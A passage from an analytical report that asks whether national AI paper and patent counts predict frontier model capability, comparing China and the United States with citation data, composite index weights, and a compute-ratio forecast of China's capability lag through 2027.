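Fang and colleagues also examine whether Chinese companies use research from public institutions. Private Chinese companies' AI patents cite state-owned companies and research institutions slightly more often than they cite other private companies (0.533 to 0.467). Fang and colleagues contrast this with American universities, which they describe as an ivory tower because about 90% of the universities' patent citations go to other research institutions. But that figure measures whom the universities cite, not who uses their work. The study's figure for American companies citing research institutions is 0.475, more than twice the 0.212 for private Chinese companies. The rest of the 0.533 is citations to state-owned companies. Chinese companies do use university research, but these figures don't show that they use it more than American companies do.

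### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something different about what should happen next, or about what a closer look would find.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers supplied the ideas | Chinese labs use Chinese methods earlier or better than foreign labs do | DeepSeek had a head start with GRPO, but Meta researchers used it within about a year |
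| Chinese research trained the people | Locally trained researchers staff the best Chinese labs | Over half of DeepSeek's authors have wholly Chinese careers |
| Research made it easier to use foreign ideas | Chinese labs quickly reproduce methods that others keep secret | DeepSeek published a reasoning method four months after o1-preview |
| American models' answers did most of the work | Chinese progress slows sharply once American companies block distillation | Too early to say, though DeepSeek's researchers expect a lag of nine months |

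The evidence suggests that China has been catching up more because of its people and its ability to absorb outside research than because of the ideas in Chinese papers. Distillation and chips probably affect how far behind Chinese models are at any given time, but neither explains why Chinese companies could make such good use of them. Even so, a strong research base may have been enough without a lead.

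China's large research workforce may explain its many good labs better than it explains why its best one is close to the frontier. DeepSeek's first five papers had 223 authors, under 1% of the 30,000 active Chinese researchers in Hook's study. By a rough calculation, if ability follows a bell curve and one lab could hire the best 223, the weakest of them would be about 2.4 standard deviations above average, or 2.2 if there were only 15,000 researchers to choose from. China could therefore have lost half its AI researchers with little effect on its best possible lab. For 15 labs of that size, halving the pool would lower the weakest hire from 1.2 standard deviations above average to 0.8, a larger drop.

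The simplest useful test would be to study the careers of American labs' staff in the same way. Zegart and Johnston compared the o1 authors' citation records but not where they had trained. If many staff at American labs trained in China or India, researchers would be moving between countries nearly as easily as papers do, and the country that trains them would not reliably be the one where they build models.

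Chinese labs also depend on the United States in different ways, which could help separate the effects of the chip rule and the distillation defences of late 2026. Moonshot relies on chips rented abroad, so both measures should affect it. Meituan says it trained a large model on Chinese chips, so the chip rule should affect it less. If both companies slow down by a similar amount in 2027, distillation probably helped them more than the chips did. If only Moonshot slows down, the chips probably mattered more.

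## What does research output signal, and what predicts capability better?

China's research seems to have helped its AI companies mainly by training the people they hired. A paper count should therefore at least show how many trained people a country has.

### What paper counts measure well

Stanford HAI publishes the data company Zeki's estimates of how many AI authors and inventors 21 countries had in 2025. The 21 include every country in Hung's tables except China, which leaves ten to compare. Eight of the ten rank in the same order by papers as by people, except that Canada and France tie on papers. Japan and South Korea rank third and fourth by papers but ninth and tenth by people, which lowers the rank correlation across the ten to 0.41. Zeki may find a smaller share of the researchers in those two countries. It also identifies people partly through their research, so its estimates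 are bound to agree somewhat with paper counts.

Paper counts are a worse guide to the size of the differences between countries. India's share of the world's papers is about four-fifths of the American share, but the United States has more than four times as many AI authors and inventors. About 42% of those in the United States have a PhD, compared with 19% of those in India, so the United States has roughly ten times as many with PhDs.

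A paper count also shows how widely a country applies AI. Stanford HAI's classifier labelled 46% of the AI papers of 2024 as computer vision, 21% as natural language processing and 13% as generative AI. Papers can have several labels, so at most about a third concerned language or generative models. The rest covered other work, such as recognising objects in images.

Government priorities affect the count too. Government institutions wrote 25% of China's AI papers in 2024, about twice their share in the United States. Incentives to publish also matter. Researchers write far fewer papers after leaving universities for companies, though they presumably haven't become less capable. A university that promotes staff based on how many papers they write can raise a country's total without more research taking place.

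### Which topics matter for frontier models

China's lead is clearest in applied research. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China AI Research by Topic* compares the two countries in the twelve largest AI topics in OpenAlex from 2021 to 2025. He finds that China leads in most of the large applied topics, while the United States remains stronger in selected frontier areas. He uses full counting and excludes articles with no known country. Because he selects topics by size, his comparison would miss a small field that matters a great deal to frontier labs.

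An older CSET study gives a better idea of which topics those labs need. It grouped related papers into clusters and identified those in which each country had an unusually large share of highly cited and top-conference papers. China's strengths were general computer vision and applications to surveillance and industry. American strengths included Transformers, deep reinforcement learning, and AI ethics and safety.

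Transformers and reinforcement learning later became the main ingredients of reasoning models. In 2019, when the study's data end, the two countries were level in the top 5% of papers by citations. Paper topics would have given a forecaster more reason to expect an American lead in language models than that total alone.

That advantage may have since disappeared. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research* reports that the December 2025 edition of ASPI's tracker of highly cited papers put China ahead in generative AI and computer vision, with a "high" risk that China would monopolise both. In the next edition, covering papers from 2021 to 2025, China also took the lead in natural language processing. It now leads in 69 of ASPI's 74 technologies, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*.

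ASPI makes stronger claims for these rankings in some places than in others. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) says that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. The later article adds that the data point to a country's "future technological level". The tests of national paper counts gave little support to this leading-indicator claim.

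Even counting papers by topic misses some of what a frontier lab needs. Most databases probably classify research on making thousands of chips work together under computer networks or hardware, and much of the practical knowledge never appears in a paper.

### Comparing eight predictors

The next table compares paper counts with seven other ways of predicting which country will have the best models. The last column shows how well each one fits the American lead over China.

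| Predictor | What it measures | How soon it is available | How it can mislead | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | Volume of published research | More than a year late | Researchers split one result into several papers | Wrong order: China had 2.4 times as many in 2024 |
| Most-cited papers | Influence on other researchers | More than a year late, then revised | Authors cite one another; reports on finished models count | Right order, but only 46 to 41 in 2024 |
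| Frontier labs' papers | Methods that labs choose to share | Immediately, if anyone reads them | Labs withhold their best results | Poor as a count, useful to read |
| Patents | Inventions that owners want to protect | More than a year late | Subsidies and targets reward filing | Wrong order: China had six times as many in 2024 |
| Large training runs | Compute that went into a finished model | Weeks to a year, often as estimates | Labs disclose little, and can waste compute | Right order, with large exceptions |
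| Installed AI chips | Compute that labs could use next | Quarterly for some suppliers | Smuggling, foreign rental, idle chips | Right order: the US has 5 to 14 times as much compute |
| Company spending | Ability to buy chips and hire staff | Quarterly for listed companies | Announced plans; spending unrelated to models | Right order, though Meta spends heavily without leading |
| Latest measured capability | What the best models can already do | Days to weeks after release | Training on test questions; favourable choice of tests | Right order, and the only one that gives a lag directly |

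Paper counts come out too late to be useful for most short-term forecasts. The paper data in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition were more than a year old, while Chinese models were only about seven months behind. By the time a forecaster sees a change in the number of papers, developers have usually released another one or two generations of models.

Papers from frontier labs are useful mostly for their content, not their number. Stanford HAI's chart of highly cited papers lists 15 organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among them. Yet DeepSeek's mathematics paper described GRPO, the reinforcement learning method later used to train R1, in February 2024, eleven months before R1 came out. But recognising promising methods in papers takes expertise, and many of those methods fail.

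Training compute has better statistical support as a predictor of capability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens (2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to greater training compute. Company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences across all the models in the study.

The 80–90% figure probably applies more to why new models beat old ones than to which of two rivals will win. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period of the study. Companies competing in the same month rarely differ by nearly that much, so skill can matter more. Across the nine models whose training compute and ECI scores appeared earlier, from GPT-4 to Kimi K2 Thinking, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.23. The group is small and mixed, but it includes some of the best-known models of their time.

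Mertens also measures performance with MMLU-Pro, the exam benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched a model that was far better at fixing software. Compute could matter more or less for fixing software than for answering exam questions.

Installed chips show what a lab could do next, which the record of past training runs doesn't. Developers train next year's models largely on chips they already have or have ordered, so chips affect capability through a specific mechanism and after a short delay, both of which paper counts lack. But a national chip total doesn't show whether the companies that know how to train frontier models can get those chips.

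The best starting point for a forecast is the most recent capability gap, preferably as an average. By the end of 2025, a forecaster could have known that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Predicting the same lag for the next three leading Chinese releases (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) would have given an average error of 1.4 months. Predicting that each release would have the same lag as the one before it would have given an error of 2.4 months, because the lag varies so much between releases. The lag formula, with a compute ratio of 7 and eightfold yearly growth in effective compute, would have given an error of 4.8 months. Three releases are too few to show which method is best, but the simple average did well and can be calculated without a theory about chips or research.

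### Patents show a similar mismatch

China also leads in AI patents by volume, with 74% of those granted in 2024 against 12% for the United States, but the United States leads by influence. Stanford HAI finds that American patents received 51.9% of forward citations (citations to AI patents from later ones), while Chinese patents received 29.8%.

The two pairs of figures cover different periods. The citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024, including years when the American share of grants was much higher (it peaked at 42.8% in 2015). Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. Still, 44% of Chinese patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

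Citation habits may account for part of the American advantage. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, and American applicants usually list many earlier patents because US law requires them to disclose relevant ones they know about. These habits may also explain why two sources disagree about whether American or Chinese inventors learn more from the other. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Using the measure that adjusts for the number of patents available to cite, SCCEI reports the opposite. Both could be right if American filings contain more citations of every kind.

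The size of China's lead in AI patents depends on how they are defined, much as its lead in papers depends on the database. Stanford HAI counted about six times as many AI patents for China as for the United States in 2024, while SCCEI counted fewer than four times as many in 2023. SCCEI's brief describes a new classifier that finds 91% of true AI patents. The US patent office's tool finds fewer than 40%, and most of the patents it flags are unrelated to AI.

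China's AI patents evidently have some commercial value, though some people suspect that the country's patents are mostly a response to subsidies and official targets. SCCEI's brief measured how much a company's share price rises on the day it receives a patent, after allowing for the wider market. AI patents brought a larger rise than other patents in both countries, and this held for Chinese state-owned companies too.

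But that value has little to do with frontier models. IBM and Microsoft rank first and second in almost every area of American AI patenting, ahead of Google, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the leaders. In China, Tencent and Baidu lead in most areas, and State Grid, the country's main electricity network operator, is also among the top patent holders. Yet Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had the best Chinese models at the end of 2025.

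### How composite rankings weight papers

National AI rankings usually combine papers with many other indicators. The best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe in detail. Their 2024 edition scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups called pillars. For each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100, the lowest gets 0 and the rest fall in proportion between them. A country's pillar score p is the weighted average of its indicators, and its overall score is

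V = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈),

where each W is the weight of a pillar. Four senior members of the AI Index team proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Users can change them. Multiplying an indicator's weight within its pillar by the pillar's own weight gives its share of the whole index.

| Indicator | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| Journal and conference papers on AI | 5.7% |
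| Conference submissions on responsible AI | 5.7% |
| Citations to AI papers | 6.1% |
| AI patents | 3.3% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private investment | 3.6% |
| Number and power of supercomputers | 8.8% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |

Papers and citations together make up about 17.5% of the index, nearly five times as much as notable models. Internet speed counts for slightly more than notable models. The supercomputer figures come from the Top500 list, which leaves out many companies' AI clusters because owners choose whether to submit their machines. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the tool lacks data on data centres.

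Britain ranked above India in the 2023 overall ranking, but changing the weights reversed their order. Britain came third overall with 27.2 points and India fourth with 25.5. In the tool's Innovation sub-index, which includes only research and infrastructure and gives papers and citations about 26% of the weight, India rose to third and Britain fell below fourth. India had ranked first in the world for citations to conference papers. Britain relied much more on education and policy, and at least 70% of its overall score came from outside research and infrastructure. The change in order therefore comes partly from dropping the other pillars and only partly from the higher weight on papers.

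Putting China ahead of the United States would take a much larger change, because the American lead in that edition was 30 points. If China scored 100 for papers and the United States about 40, close to the ratio in OpenAlex, an index combining the old score with paper counts would put China first once papers made up about a third of the weight. ASPI's tracker shows the result of the opposite weighting, since it uses only highly cited papers.

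Revisions to Stanford's AI vibrancy tool can affect a country's rank as much as changes in the country itself. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, by Fattorini and colleagues, introduced a streamlined set of indicators and data for 2024. India ranked third with 21.6 points, ahead of South Korea and Britain, and Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reported that it had climbed from seventh in an earlier year. But the tool's previous edition had ranked India fourth for that same year, which would make the climb one place rather than four. India's third place is also weak evidence about frontier models, since the country had no listed notable model in 2025 while South Korea had five.

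The American lead over China grew to about 42 points in the new edition, according to scores in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, but the change in indicators makes it hard to know how much of that growth is real. The United States ranks third in two other indices, the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation index and the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI, according to a Federal Reserve note (2025). The note warns that the choice and weighting of indicators can obscure core measures of AI performance. These indices may help a government find weaknesses in its schools or laws, but a forecaster of frontier capability would do better to look at the few relevant indicators separately.

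### A forecast for China at the end of 2027

China is the obvious case of a country with many papers and few chips. Its average lag of seven months, both from 2023 to 2025 and in early 2026, is a reasonable starting point. The lag formula overestimates that figure, so it is safer to use the formula only for changes. If R₀ is today's ratio of American to Chinese compute, R₁ is the ratio at the end of 2027 and g is the yearly growth in effective compute, then

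forecast lag in months = 7 + 12 × ln(R₁ / R₀) / ln(g).

The table uses R₀ = 7 and g = 8.

| What happens in 2027 | Compute ratio | Forecast lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese compute grows as fast as American compute | 7 | 7 months |
| Chinese compute grows only half as much | 14 | 11 months |
| China can buy any chips it can afford, with spending as in 2026 | about 6 | 6 months |
| China can buy any chips, and doubles its spending relative to the US | about 3 | 2 months |

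Strict enforcement of the new rule on foreign data centres could lead to the outcome in the second row. World compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so China's share would halve in a year even if its own compute grew by 65%.

Funding matters most in the third and fourth rows. American companies were expected to spend about six times as much as Chinese companies on AI infrastructure in 2026. If the US lifted all chip controls but this spending ratio stayed the same, the compute ratio would fall only to about 6, and the lag would shrink by only about a month. A large improvement requires both chips and money. The forecast doesn't adjust separately for funding because most of that money buys compute.

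Research output matters only when new resources arrive, because it bears on how quickly developers can use them. If the scenario in the fourth row came true but Chinese labs achieved only half of the possible gain by the end of 2027, the lag would be between four and five months instead of two. China would probably do better than that, since it has many experienced teams. A country with equally few chips and hardly any experienced researchers could take years to benefit much from a large delivery.

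The number of people in a country who have trained large models would be more useful for predicting its frontier AI capability than the number of papers it publishes. If China published twice as many papers in 2027 and nothing else changed, the forecast of its capability would stay the same.

These figures are rough. They would all be lower if we started from the shorter lag that DeepSeek's researchers estimated, and they could all rise by several months if distillation ended. The ratio of 3 in the last row is also optimistic for a single year, since China would have to build the data centres as well as pay for them.

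The method also needs a measured starting lag. If a country's best model has no score on a common scale, a forecaster should get that model tested before estimating anything from the country's chips or papers.

### When papers should count for more

Paper counts could become a better predictor if developers found a method that made scale much less important. Among smaller models, Mertens finds that some developers already get as much from their compute as others would from 61 times more. That factor is larger than any of the estimated compute ratios between the United States and China. If small models were good enough to compete at the frontier, skill could easily outweigh a shortage of chips.

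Papers would become useful predictors of capability only if extra compute added little once a developer had the published method. Publishing methods that need little compute would not be enough, because companies with more chips can adopt published methods too, as they did with reasoning training.

The number of research teams would then matter far more. In the earlier example, none of country A's 100 small teams could afford a frontier model. If the cost fell far enough, all of them could try, and the best would probably be more skilled than the best of country B's four. A paper count is a reasonable proxy for the number of such teams, so it would predict capability even if few of the papers contributed an idea.

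If scale became less important, universities would probably show the first signs. They now build hardly any notable models on their own, so several university models near the top of a general capability index would be strong evidence of the change. Another sign would be if companies repeatedly failed to beat rivals with a tenth of their compute after both had adopted the same method.

Paper counts may also deserve more weight in ten-year forecasts than in one-year forecasts. In ten years, today's chips will be obsolete, but many of the students now writing their first papers will be running research teams. The forecast would still have to account for where those students go to work.
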